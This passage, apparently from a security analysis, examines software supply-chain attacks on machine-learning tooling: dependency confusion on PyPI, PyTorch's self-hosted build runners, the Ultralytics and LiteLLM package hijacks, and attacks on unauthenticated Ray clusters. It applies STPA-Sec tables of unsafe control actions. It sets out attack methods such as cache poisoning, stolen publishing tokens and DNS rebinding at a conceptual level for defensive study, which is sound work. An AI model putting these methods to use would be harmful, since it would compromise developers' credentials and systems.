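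Another option is to change how the installer chooses between indexes. uv's *Pip Compatibility* explains that uv searches the extra index before PyPI and stops at the first index that has the package. With that rule, uv would have found PyTorch's copy of torchtriton and stopped without searching PyPI. However, if the private index holds an old copy of a public package, uv will not find the newer version on PyPI. The rule also gives no protection when a private package is missing from its own index, because uv then searches PyPI.

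The developers of uv call pip's behaviour "unsafe-best-match". *PEP 766*, a Python Enhancement Proposal that compares the two rules, uses the neutral term "version priority" and argues that pip's rule becomes a concern only when someone adds an index that may contain malicious packages. That describes the rule fairly, but PyPI is pip's default index and anyone can publish on it.

Stufft's PEP 708 would have let installers tell whether the same name on two indexes referred to the same project. An index's operator could declare that one of its projects tracks a project elsewhere, as a mirror does. A project's owner could also list all the indexes where the project appears, and the list would count only if those indexes all had matching declarations. An installer that found the same name on two indexes without such a declaration would stop with an error.

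Under this rule, an attacker could still block installations by registering a name, and Stufft acknowledges that torchtriton's users could have been unable to install it until someone resolved the clash. But a failed installation does much less harm than a stolen SSH key. He also recommended that installers let users choose the right index for a package.

The proposal needed work on PyPI, pip and at least one other index. Python's packaging community accepted it provisionally, on condition that this work was done, but rejected it in 2026, after three years, because the conditions had not been met. PyPA's manual still describes the version rule and now warns that adding an extra index for private packages is unsafe.

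### The build machines

All these defences work only if the package on PyTorch's own index is genuine. In 2023, security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski showed that an outsider could have tampered with PyTorch's releases at their source.

PyTorch develops its code on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change. The build pipeline tests each proposal, which can mean running a stranger's code. GitHub offers machines that it starts for a single job and then deletes, but a project can also connect its own machines, called self-hosted runners. These often keep running from one job to the next, so a malicious job can leave something behind. DevClass reports that GitHub recommends using them only for private repositories, where strangers cannot submit jobs. PyTorch used them for its public repository, probably in part because it has to test on hardware such as AMD's GPUs.

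Maintainer approval was meant to keep strangers' jobs off these machines, but GitHub's default setting required it only for first-time contributors. Willison (2024) explains that the researchers first submitted a typo correction. Once a maintainer had accepted it, they counted as contributors, and the pipeline ran their later jobs without approval.

The researchers obtained credentials belonging to PyTorch's other build jobs from these machines. Praetorian, the security company where Stawinski worked, says they could have added code to PyTorch's main branch, uploaded malicious releases and planted backdoors in other PyTorch projects. They published no malicious code, but they changed the title of one release to prove that they could alter releases. They did not try to add code to the main branch, so that claim is based on their reading of PyTorch's permissions and past changes.

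According to SecurityWeek, Khan had first used the technique against GitHub's own repository for the software images that its build machines run, and received a $20,000 reward.

The demonstration involved two unsafe control actions:

- *The build pipeline starts an outsider's job on one of PyTorch's own machines when no maintainer has approved that job [H3].*
- *The build pipeline starts a job that carries release credentials on a machine where an outsider's code may still be running [H3].*

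H3 is the hazard that a released package does not match its reviewed source. Two assumptions in the pipeline's process model are that whoever triggered a job had permission and that the build machine is clean. The researchers made both false. The permission was technically valid, but the maintainer who granted it by accepting a harmless typo fix did not know that this authorised all the jobs that followed. Willison suggests that GitHub should make it more obvious when an approval has this effect. That would improve the feedback to the maintainer.

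Khan and Stawinski recommended requiring approval for jobs from all outside collaborators. They also advised projects to run outsiders' jobs on GitHub's machines, or on isolated machines that each handle only one job. However, maintainers of a busy project would have to approve many jobs, and GitHub's machines may lack the hardware that the tests need. PyTorch did not adopt the stricter approval rule and added other controls instead. Khan and Stawinski had not studied these closely enough to say whether they were sufficient.

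The researchers had reported the problem to Meta, which ran the reward programme, in August 2023. By October Meta considered it mitigated, but the researchers disagreed. Discussions continued until December, when Meta paid them $5,000 plus 10 per cent for the delay. Earlier that year another researcher, Marcus Young, had run code on one of PyTorch's build machines and received $10,000, so PyTorch already had a warning about this part of its infrastructure.

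In the torchtriton incident, the installers on users' machines made the unsafe choice, and PyTorch's build pipeline was not at fault. If criminals had found the flaw in the build machines first, installers could have chosen the right package from the right index and still received malicious code. A hash recorded from that release would also have matched, because the malicious file would have been the official one. An attacker with a stolen publishing token can create the same problem. Securing the build machines would not have stopped the malicious torchtriton, which never passed through them.

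## Hijacked package releases: Ultralytics in 2024 and LiteLLM in 2026

In December 2024, attackers carried out the kind of attack that Khan and Stawinski had shown to be possible with PyTorch. They published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python library for training and running models that recognise objects in images. Pip fetched the right package from the right index, but the package contained a cryptocurrency miner. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, date the attack to 4–7 December and say the malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, reports that one user noticed that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and another saw a processor running at full load.

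The first malicious Ultralytics releases came from the project's own build pipeline. Pipelines often keep files from earlier jobs in a cache so that later jobs run faster. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attackers tampered with this cache, and the pipeline then built their code into the package. They published the later releases without the pipeline, using a PyPI publishing token that the project had failed to revoke.

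Ultralytics no longer needed that token because it had adopted trusted publishing, in which maintainers register their release workflow with PyPI and PyPI gives that workflow a short-lived token. PyPI still accepts long-lived tokens from projects that use trusted publishing, and this one was probably left over from before the change.

Trusted publishing helped the investigators. It let the pipeline publish each release with an attestation, a signed statement of which workflow had published the file. The first malicious releases had attestations, so the investigators knew to look inside the pipeline. The later ones had none and matched no activity in the source repository, which pointed to a stolen token.

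### LiteLLM in March 2026: in through the security scanner

LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards an application's requests to language models from many companies. It often stores the access keys for those companies' models, which makes it attractive to thieves. It isn't a training framework, but agent frameworks and other AI tools depend on it, so it can end up on a machine whose owner never chose to install it.

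The attack started at another company, Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, a scanner that checks software for security problems. About three weeks before 19 March, somebody stole an access token from Trivy's GitHub project. Akamai (2026) attributes the theft to a misconfigured workflow that used `pull_request_target`, a GitHub setting that can let a job started by a stranger's proposed change access the project's secrets. Aqua replaced only some of its credentials, and a group called TeamPCP still had working access on 19 March.

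That day the group published an altered version of Trivy, 0.69.4, through an account Aqua used for automation. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, a ready-made build step that runs the scanner. A tag is a label that a project can move from one version of its code to another, so a build pipeline that requests a tag gets whatever version it points to at that moment.

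LiteLLM's build pipeline used Trivy to scan its own code. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company, identify three weaknesses. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it picked up the altered one. All of its steps shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to the registries for LiteLLM's images. The altered scanner could read those credentials. Dholakia and Jaff say the pipeline used the build service CircleCI. LinuxBot (2026), in *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days*, a copy of an LWN news item, instead blames the project's use of the GitHub build step. Either way, the pipeline fetched a tool that its supplier, or an attacker, could change without LiteLLM's knowledge.

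On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon followed. LiteLLM at first suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account (*Security Update*, 2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the uploads to a token exposed through Trivy, which fits Dholakia and Jaff's account. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its repository's main branch, so a review of the source would not have caught the attack.

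Both versions contained a program that searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and access tokens for Kubernetes clusters. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the program in 1.82.7 ran only when some code imported LiteLLM's gateway module. Version 1.82.8 added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads files of this type whenever it starts and can run code in them, so starting a training program on a machine with this version installed would have run the malware, even if the training program didn't use LiteLLM.

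The startup file also exposed the malware, which a more careful attacker might have kept hidden for longer. Each Python process the malware launched read the startup file and launched another, until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a developer named McMahon traced the crash to the package he had just installed, then published his findings.

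### Forty minutes or two and a half hours?

Dholakia and Jaff say the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, which keeps users from installing a suspect package while staff investigate. Some public advisories put the quarantine at almost three hours after upload.

PyPI's figure is the most credible. PyPI runs the server that delivered the files, and it received the first user report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine after 40 minutes can't be right. LiteLLM's advice to users is also more cautious than its own estimate. The company warns anyone who installed an unpinned copy between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, and by 16:00 it had worked with PyPI to delete the packages.

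If the upload was at 10:39, the quarantine came at about 13:11. LiteLLM's advisory includes user-written scripts that search old build logs for jobs that installed the malicious versions. By default, the search stops at 12:44 UTC, so it would miss jobs that started in the last 27 minutes of the exposure.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions during the attack. It estimates that LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times over the same period. The malicious downloads were about 46 per cent of that expected total, so PyPI concludes that 40–50 per cent of installations took the latest version instead of a pinned one. The estimate assumes that the installation rate that day was average. As with torchtriton, the download count also overstates the number of victims.

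The best evidence of damage came in August. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Another security company, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500. A domain's presence in the archive doesn't prove that anyone later broke into that company's systems.

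In the same weeks, TeamPCP also targeted KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx, and packages on npm, the main index for JavaScript. On 27 March malicious versions of telnyx, a Python library, appeared on PyPI, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). PyPI describes such campaigns as a cycle in which malware steals publishing credentials from developers and build pipelines, and the attackers use those credentials to compromise more packages.

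Another coordinated attack in May compromised mistralai, the Python library for the French company Mistral's models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) of 12 May says the attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including mistralai 2.4.6. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't use the library.

### October 2026: the real pipeline publishes the malware

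On 21 October, LiteLLM's release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version of the package, 1.107.0. It was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and the official Docker Hub images contained it until 14:20. In March those images had been safe because LiteLLM pinned the packages inside them, but this time the attacker controlled the process that built them.

The malware again ran whenever Python started. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, analyse how it used Python's startup files to steal credentials and load more code. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) points out that even running pip to check for the bad version triggered the malware. The malware looked for cloud credentials and the login files of AI coding tools, and tried to read the provider keys stored in LiteLLM's database.

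The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads from PyPI, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). Within five hours, the attacker had begun testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models each one could access. Wiz links this to LLMjacking, in which thieves run AI services at their victims' expense.

Help Net Security and IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* both report LiteLLM's first explanation, that the attacker found engineers' GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal server. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sometimes included such a token in a response, which LiteLLM could log. LiteLLM (2026) has since warned that parts of its early updates were wrong or incomplete, and directs readers to an analysis from 23 October.

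The Vanguard USA's summary of that analysis gives a simpler cause. On 27 May a configuration file was added to a public repository with the master key to a LiteLLM server that ran an experimental platform for AI agents. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the platform, which held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The platform needed a token only to propose code changes, but this one gave full access to all of the company's repositories. The attacker then used build jobs to steal two engineers' tokens.

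According to IT-Administrator, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the rules that protected the release code and to change the release workflow. The workflow now took its source from Berri-AI/litellm, a copy of the real project, BerriAI/litellm, with a hyphen added to the name. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. The official source on GitHub never contained the malware.

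### Should the reforms after March have stopped it?

After the March attack, LiteLLM paused releases and rebuilt its pipeline. Dholakia lists the main changes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. The company moved security scans and unit tests into isolated environments. It moved releases to a repository separate from the tests and replaced a stored PyPI token with trusted publishing. It also began signing its images and blocked changes to published Docker version tags.

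These measures were sensible responses to the March attack. An altered scanner in an isolated environment could not have read a publishing token from another environment, and trusted publishing left no permanent PyPI token to steal. But the measures would not have been expected to stop an attacker who could operate the pipeline as an engineer. PyPI accepted version 1.107.0 because it came from the registered workflow, and the image's signature was valid because the pipeline had signed it. Fixed version tags protected old releases, but a new release gets a new tag, and tags such as "latest" have to stay movable.

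Another safeguard had a better chance of stopping the attack. LiteLLM had allowed only one account to publish releases and had tied that account to a particular laptop in its office, so a stolen token would not have been enough to use it. But earlier that week the team had relaxed the rule so that two engineers could send out daily fixes. Any two engineers could then start and approve a release, and the attacker controlled both of the accounts needed to do so.

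The stricter rule might not have held. The attacker had owner-level access and had already turned off other protections, so they could perhaps have removed this one too. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The controls look less independent in the later analysis, since one owner's token let the attacker reach the other two tokens and the release code.

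LiteLLM has since begun revoking all the tokens for its internal systems and suppliers' platforms. In November it stopped signing images with a stored key, which someone could have stolen. This change would not have prevented the October release, because the pipeline itself signed the malicious images.

### Unsafe commands at the pipeline and the index

An analysis of how a malicious release gets onto PyPI has to include PyPI itself as an eighth controller. Its control actions are accepting uploads, offering files to installers and quarantining projects. Its feedback is the credential submitted with each upload and reports from users. Its process model assumes that anyone with a valid token is acting for the maintainers.

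The cases involve six unsafe control actions. H3 is a release that does not match its reviewed source, and H1 is unreviewed code running with training credentials.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build pipeline | Builds a release from cached files when an attacker may have altered the cache | H3 | Ultralytics |
| Build pipeline | Starts an unpinned scanner when the publishing token is readable in the same environment | H3 | LiteLLM, March |
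| Build pipeline | Publishes a release when its source is not the project's own repository | H3 | LiteLLM, October |
| Index | Accepts an upload when the person using the token does not act for the maintainers | H3 | Ultralytics; LiteLLM, March |
| Index | Keeps offering a release after people have identified malware in it | H1 | LiteLLM, March and October |
| Engineering organisation | Does not revoke a credential when an outsider may have a copy | H3 | Ultralytics; Trivy; LiteLLM, October |

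The last row is the most striking because the same omission occurred at three organisations. Each had a reason to cancel a credential, and at least two had started to do so. The LiteLLM staff who marked the keys for revocation probably believed the job was done, and they had no feedback to show otherwise. The remedy is a constraint requiring the organisation to treat a credential as active until a test shows that the service rejects it. This test is easy for a single key but harder after an incident like the one at Trivy, where staff first have to work out which credentials the attacker could have seen.

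In March, PyPI's servers worked as intended. The attackers uploaded a new version with a token that PyPI accepted, and PyPI received no information at the time of the upload that could have shown the release wasn't from the maintainers. One security constraint for the index is therefore to accept a release only if it comes from the process that the maintainers have registered. Trusted publishing enforces this, provided that maintainers also revoke their older tokens.

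The October attack showed the limit of that constraint. PyPI now relied on the registered workflow, rather than a token, as proof that an upload came from the maintainers. The attacker had altered that workflow and used engineers' tokens to start and approve it. The attack combined two of the four causal routes, a replaced program and a forged command, and both took effect before the upload reached PyPI.

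The pipeline must publish only packages it built from the approved version of the project's source code. The check that enforces this must run where someone who controls the pipeline cannot change it, or an attacker could remove it.

PyPI's slow response is harder to fix. In March, PyPI took 1 hour and 12 minutes to quarantine LiteLLM after the first report, and people filed 13 reports. If one report were enough, anyone could block a popular package by filing a false one. PyPI's automatic system, which gives more weight to trusted reporters, quarantined telnyx without waiting for staff, but that still took 1 hour and 57 minutes from the first report, longer than for LiteLLM. In October, several security companies identified the malicious LiteLLM release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid, but it stayed on PyPI for more than an hour and a half after that.

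### How the publishing defences do against these attacks

The table shows whether each defence, if set up properly, would probably have protected users who installed the package from PyPI.

| Defence | Ultralytics, altered cache | Ultralytics, old token | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing, with old tokens revoked | No | Yes | Yes, if the scanner runs in a separate job | No |
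| Attestations that installers check | No | Yes | Only if installers expected one | Yes, if they record the source and installers check it |
| Separate test and release environments | Yes, if they share no cache | No | Yes | No |
| A three-day wait before upgrading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PyPI's 14-day limit on adding files | No | No | No | No |

Trusted publishing protects well against stolen tokens, and PyPI says both LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted it after the March attacks. It doesn't protect against a compromised pipeline, so PyPI also recommends that a person approve each release, which GitHub can require before a workflow publishes anything. Approval helps only if the attacker doesn't also have the approver's credentials. A physical security key makes it less likely that an attacker can log in as the approver, but it doesn't protect a token that a developer's tools have already stored.

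Attestations could have exposed the October attack. In SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for securing builds, provenance is a record of where and how a build pipeline made a file. Help Net Security reports that the provenance for LiteLLM's malicious image listed the copied repository as the source. An automated check for the real repository's exact name would have rejected the image, though a person reading the record could easily have missed the extra hyphen in the copy's name.

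An attestation alone does not protect users. PyPI wrote in 2024 that attestations would become more useful once tools recorded a package's expected provenance and compared each new release with it. Until then, an installer has no basis for flagging a release that lacks an attestation. In March, LiteLLM listed SLSA provenance as a future step.

A more patient attacker could also pass the provenance check. With owner-level access, the October attacker could probably have put the malware in LiteLLM's real repository, making the provenance correct. But the check would at least have forced the attacker to change the public code, where anyone reading it could have seen the malware. The attacker may have used a copy to avoid this.

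Dholakia and Jaff divide unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing into separate environments. This limits what a compromised tool can reach, even if nobody has discovered the compromise. It addresses the weakness that let a compromised scanner lead to a compromised package. PyPI's advice to avoid shared caches during releases applies the same idea to the Ultralytics attack. Separation fails when one account can control all the environments, as the owner's account could at LiteLLM.

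### Waiting before an upgrade

A waiting period, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown, does best in the table because it doesn't depend on how the attacker got in. The installer ignores any release newer than a chosen age, such as three days, and someone has often found and removed the malware by the time a release is that old. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for less than three hours, and the Ultralytics versions were also gone within three days.

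In 2026, more tools began to support a waiting period before adopting new releases. PyPI notes that uv already supported one measured in days. Larson (2026) announced in April, in *pip v26.1 adds support for relative dependency cooldowns*, that pip now does too. ThreatCluster's *GitHub and PyPI Implement Time-Based Defenses Against Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes upgrades automatically, now waits 72 hours by default.

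Waiting to install new releases protects users only if someone else finds the malware first. In March, a user found it when it crashed his machine, which would not have happened if everyone had waited. In October, security companies found it within minutes, apparently by examining new releases as they appeared. Waiting works well as long as such companies keep looking and the malware is recognisable from its code. It would do much less against a subtle change that caused no crash and contacted no suspicious server.

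Waiting also delays security fixes. PyPI recommends pairing the delay with a scan for known vulnerabilities, and says that Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default. This exception seems reasonable, but if a tool relied on the publisher's own description to identify security fixes, an attacker could avoid the delay by describing a malicious release as one.

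Pip's setting controls only what pip installs, so it didn't protect people who downloaded LiteLLM's official container image under the "latest" tag in October. They needed a similar delay in the tool that fetched their images, or a fixed hash for an image they had already checked. Hash-locked requirements would also have protected anyone who didn't update their hashes during the attack from the malicious packages.

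Fewer people seem to have installed the newest version in October. Socket, another security company, put LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, or roughly 2,300 a minute. At that rate, people would have downloaded about 230,000 copies in the 101 minutes before the quarantine, which Wiz places at 13:20. The 49,000 downloads of the malicious version are about 21 per cent of that, compared with 46 per cent in March. Pinning and waiting periods may explain part of the drop, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from different organisations and cover different hours of the day.

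### The limit on adding files to old releases

In July 2026, PyPI also began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old. A release can consist of several files, for example one for Windows and one for Linux, and maintainers used to be able to add files years later. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that someone with a stolen token could have used this to poison an old, stable release. Such an attack could have reached even users who had pinned the version number but not the hashes, since the version number would have stayed the same.

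PyPI's maintainers know of no attack that used this method, and the limit would not have affected the attacks on Ultralytics or LiteLLM, because the attackers published new versions each time. It blocks a method they might otherwise have tried next. The idea dates from January 2024, and according to LinuxBot's news item, Python's developers took it up again after the March attacks.

PyPI's 14-day limit on adding files to a release seems likely to disrupt few maintainers. In *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a discussion on Python's forum, a participant found 1,295 projects that had added a file at least 14 days after a release in roughly the past year. The participant expected two or three projects a day to run into the new error until maintainers learned to publish a new version instead. A one-day limit would have affected 2,478 projects. The longer limit disrupts fewer projects,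 but it still lets someone with a stolen token add a malicious file within two weeks of a release. PyPI also tells users not to rely on the limit yet, because their tools have no standard way to check whether a release is closed to new files.

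## Ray clusters: job submission without authentication

Ray is an open-source orchestrator that spreads Python programs across many machines. Until late 2025 it had no built-in way to check who was submitting a job, so attackers could take over an exposed cluster without any credentials, whereas publishing malicious versions of LiteLLM required stolen ones.

### What it means to submit a job

Large models need more memory and computing power than one machine has. Ray lets an engineer write a fairly ordinary Python program and run its parts on many machines at once. Companies use it to train models, compare training settings and serve finished models to users. Oligo Security, an application security company, names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI as Ray users, citing Ray's developer, Anyscale.

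One machine in each cluster, the head node, keeps track of the others and assigns work to them. It normally also hosts the Jobs API, through which people and programs submit work, and a web dashboard that shows the cluster's machines and jobs. A job is a command, usually one that starts a training script or something similar, but Ray accepts any command the machine could run. Whoever can submit a job can therefore use the files, credentials and GPUs available to Ray.

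In late 2023 the security company Bishop Fox reported that Ray's dashboard and a related interface did not authenticate users. An outsider who could reach them could submit jobs, delete other people's jobs and get into every machine in the cluster. The finding was listed publicly as vulnerability CVE-2023-48022.

### The first ShadowRay campaign

On 26 March 2024, Oligo announced that attackers were using this opening, which it named ShadowRay. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters and could read the intruders' commands in the job histories on the dashboards. The oldest sign of intrusion, dated 5 September 2023, was a reverse shell, a connection that gives an intruder a command line on the victim's machine. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, therefore dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. The victims included organisations in education,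 cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals.

Most of the clusters Oligo identified had cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells on them. One attacker's account ranked 148th among 3,216 miners in its mining pool. On some machines the intruders also copied password hashes, the scrambled form in which computers store users' passwords.

Oligo found that attackers could also reach passwords for production databases, private SSH keys, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack, the payment company Stripe and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Many clusters ran with full administrator rights. Some of the Hugging Face tokens allowed their holder to overwrite published models, so an intruder could have used those models to attack anyone who downloaded them. Oligo also warns that attackers could have tampered with models during training, but it doesn't describe a case of this.

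Oligo estimated that the machines it had observed in a few weeks could be worth almost a billion dollars. The estimate reflects rental prices, which reached $858,480 a year for the most expensive machine on Amazon's cloud. At that rate, fewer than 1,200 machines would cost a billion dollars a year to rent. The estimate gives an idea of how much computing power was exposed, but it does not measure what the attackers earned or the victims lost.

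### How ShadowRay 2.0 spread

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report that Oligo discovered a second campaign in early November 2025, which may have been active since September 2024. They attribute it to a different group, which called itself IronErn440. The group exploited the same lack of authentication as the first attackers but made far more use of Ray's own features.

To find victims, the group sent many Ray dashboards a small test job that contacted a server the attackers could watch. Each contact revealed a cluster that had run the job. The next job used Ray to list all the working machines in the cluster and run the malware on each one. Because Ray distributes work across a cluster, the attackers did not have to break into the other machines separately.

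The compromised clusters then sent test jobs to other Ray dashboards, and each newly compromised cluster could do the same. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe the malware as self-propagating, but in the sequence they set out, the attacker sends the full program after seeing a test succeed, so the spread may have depended on the group's servers. They believe the operation was automated, partly because it recovered so quickly. After GitLab removed the group's account on 5 November, the attackers moved their malware to GitHub, and when GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours.

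Infected machines checked for a new version of the malware every 15 minutes. If a job failed, the attackers could read the error message on the victim's dashboard and correct their code. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote some of that code, because it contained the kind of explanatory notes and needless output that such models often produce.

The group mined cryptocurrency and tried to avoid detection. One program counted the cluster's processors and GPUs and requested about 60 per cent of them, leaving the rest for the owner's jobs. On one set of machines with NVIDIA A100 GPUs, the miner appeared to be using almost 24 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed zero GPU use. The attackers also used some clusters to flood other servers, possibly those of rival miners, with connections.

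One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Another victim's machine had access to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that the attackers took database passwords from job settings and could have stolen the models, but they don't say that the models were stolen.

### How many clusters did the attackers control?

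Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, though elsewhere in the same article they put the number at over 200,000. They say only that "a portion" of these servers were vulnerable or already compromised, and that some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The total is therefore not the number of machines in the botnet.

The growth in exposure is also uncertain. The article gives a figure of a few thousand servers for 2024, but a caption calls the increase tenfold, which would put the 2024 figure above 20,000. More companies were probably using Ray by 2025, and some of the additional servers may be decoys, so the numbers cannot show whether the average user had become more careless.

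Oligo reports both thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters in the first campaign. These figures are compatible, since a cluster contains many machines. Censys, a company that scans the internet, reported 315 affected hosts two days after Oligo's announcement, in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024). A scan from outside often finds only the machine with the dashboard, so these hosts could belong to hundreds of clusters. But a vulnerable host has not necessarily been compromised, and some owners may have disconnected their clusters after the news.

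### Is it a flaw?

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) announced fixes for four of the five vulnerabilities that researchers had reported in Ray that year and explained why the company would not fix the fifth, the lack of authentication. Ray is designed to run code that people send to it, so Anyscale placed the security boundary outside the cluster and treated anyone who could reach the dashboard as a trusted user. One of the four fixed bugs let an attacker run code through a malformed web address. Anyscale argued that this bug gave the attacker no new ability, because the same person could already submit the code as a job.

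According to Ray's security page, "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." Anyscale had considered adding authentication but feared that users would trust it too much and neglect to secure their networks. It conceded that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication as an extra layer in a future release.

In response, Oligo points to how people deploy Ray. Many ready-made configurations exposed the dashboard on all of a machine's network interfaces, and Oligo says Ray's official Kubernetes guide encouraged this too. The industry experts it spoke to did not know that the dashboard had a Jobs API, so a warning in the documentation does little to help users like them.

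The dispute also made the problem harder to notice. The organisation behind the public list marks contested entries as "disputed" without deciding who is right, and many scanners ignore entries with that mark. When Oligo checked in 2024, Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities did not include the problem. It does now, but its entry, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), was still marked as disputed in October 2026. Because Anyscale never issued a fix under that number, users cannot simply look up which version to install in the entry.

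Both companies have a commercial interest. Oligo sells protection for software while it runs, and Anyscale sells a hosted version of Ray that already had authentication. The hosted version weakens Anyscale's case, since the company evidently thought authentication was worth having there. A service with many customers on the internet needs authentication more than a private cluster does, but the exposed clusters were also on the internet.

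Anyscale was right that authentication would not replace a secure network. But its worry that authentication would give users false confidence is less convincing after two years in which many users had neither authentication nor a secure network. Authentication might have made some of them more careless, but requiring a secret token would still have protected their clusters from both campaigns as Oligo describes them. When Oligo presented its evidence in 2024, Anyscale referred to "misconfigured" clusters and released a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to the internet.

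Ray's lack of authentication for job submission caused harm, whether or not it counts as a vulnerability. OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, notes Anyscale's objection but classes the first campaign as an incident because independent researchers had confirmed the damage.

### A web page that could submit jobs

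Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, was the first version with built-in authentication. An administrator creates a secret token and gives it to every machine and user of the cluster. Ray then rejects requests without the token.

The same release fixed a second vulnerability, CVE-2025-62593, which affected developers who ran Ray on their own computers. To stop web pages from sending jobs to the local copy of Ray, Ray rejected requests labelled as coming from a browser. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), which reproduces the project's security advisory, explains that Firefox and Safari let a page change that label. An attacker could combine this with DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat the developer's machine as part of the attacker's website. A malicious page, or an advertisement on a legitimate one, could then run commands on the machine.

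This attack undermines the idea of a trusted network more directly than ShadowRay does. ShadowRay's victims had exposed Ray to the internet against Anyscale's advice, but this attack works even if the developer keeps Ray on a private machine, because the request comes from a browser already inside the trusted network. According to the advisory, an attacker could also use the browser to reach Ray clusters elsewhere on a company's private network.

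On 17 August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added this second vulnerability to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal agencies had until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it. Saglam's (2026) post for Anyscale, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, calls the listing accurate but identifies no attackers or victims. The listing therefore establishes that exploitation happened but gives little indication of its scale. It does not cover the older, disputed vulnerability.

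### On by default, eventually

Token authentication was off by default when Anyscale introduced it, as Saglam's 2026 post confirms. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) had said that it would ship as "an opt-out", which normally means that a feature is on unless users switch it off. An administrator who had read only that announcement could have believed that upgrading Ray would enable authentication.

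A later advisory, VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, treats leaving authentication off by default as a vulnerability in its own right and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. It credits Jonathan Leitschuh, who had also worked out the browser attack.

Ray's developers have since changed the default in stages. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns on authentication for clusters that a Python program starts on its own machine. If an administrator starts a head node by hand and no token exists, that version only logs a warning and starts the cluster without authentication. From version 2.61, according to the newer documentation, authentication is on for every cluster and the head node will not start without a token, unless an administrator explicitly turns authentication off.

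Refusing to start is safer because people easily miss a warning in a log. But it will break some clusters when they upgrade, since every machine and user needs the same token, and a hurried administrator may respond by disabling authentication.

### The unsafe commands

In STPA-Sec terms, Ray is the orchestrator, and its process model treats anyone who submits a job as authorised to run code. Two hazards from the earlier analysis apply, H1 (unreviewed code runs with training credentials) and H4 (an unauthorised party commands the cluster). Covering attacks that delay legitimate work requires the optional fifth hazard, H5 (the cluster cannot run approved jobs).

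| Unsafe control action | Hazard | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ray starts a job when the person who submitted it has no permission to use the cluster | H1, H4 | Both ShadowRay campaigns |
| Ray starts a job when a web page has submitted it through a developer's browser | H1, H4 | CVE-2025-62593 |
| Ray does not start an approved job when an intruder's job has reserved the machines it needs | H5 | Inferred from ShadowRay 2.0 |
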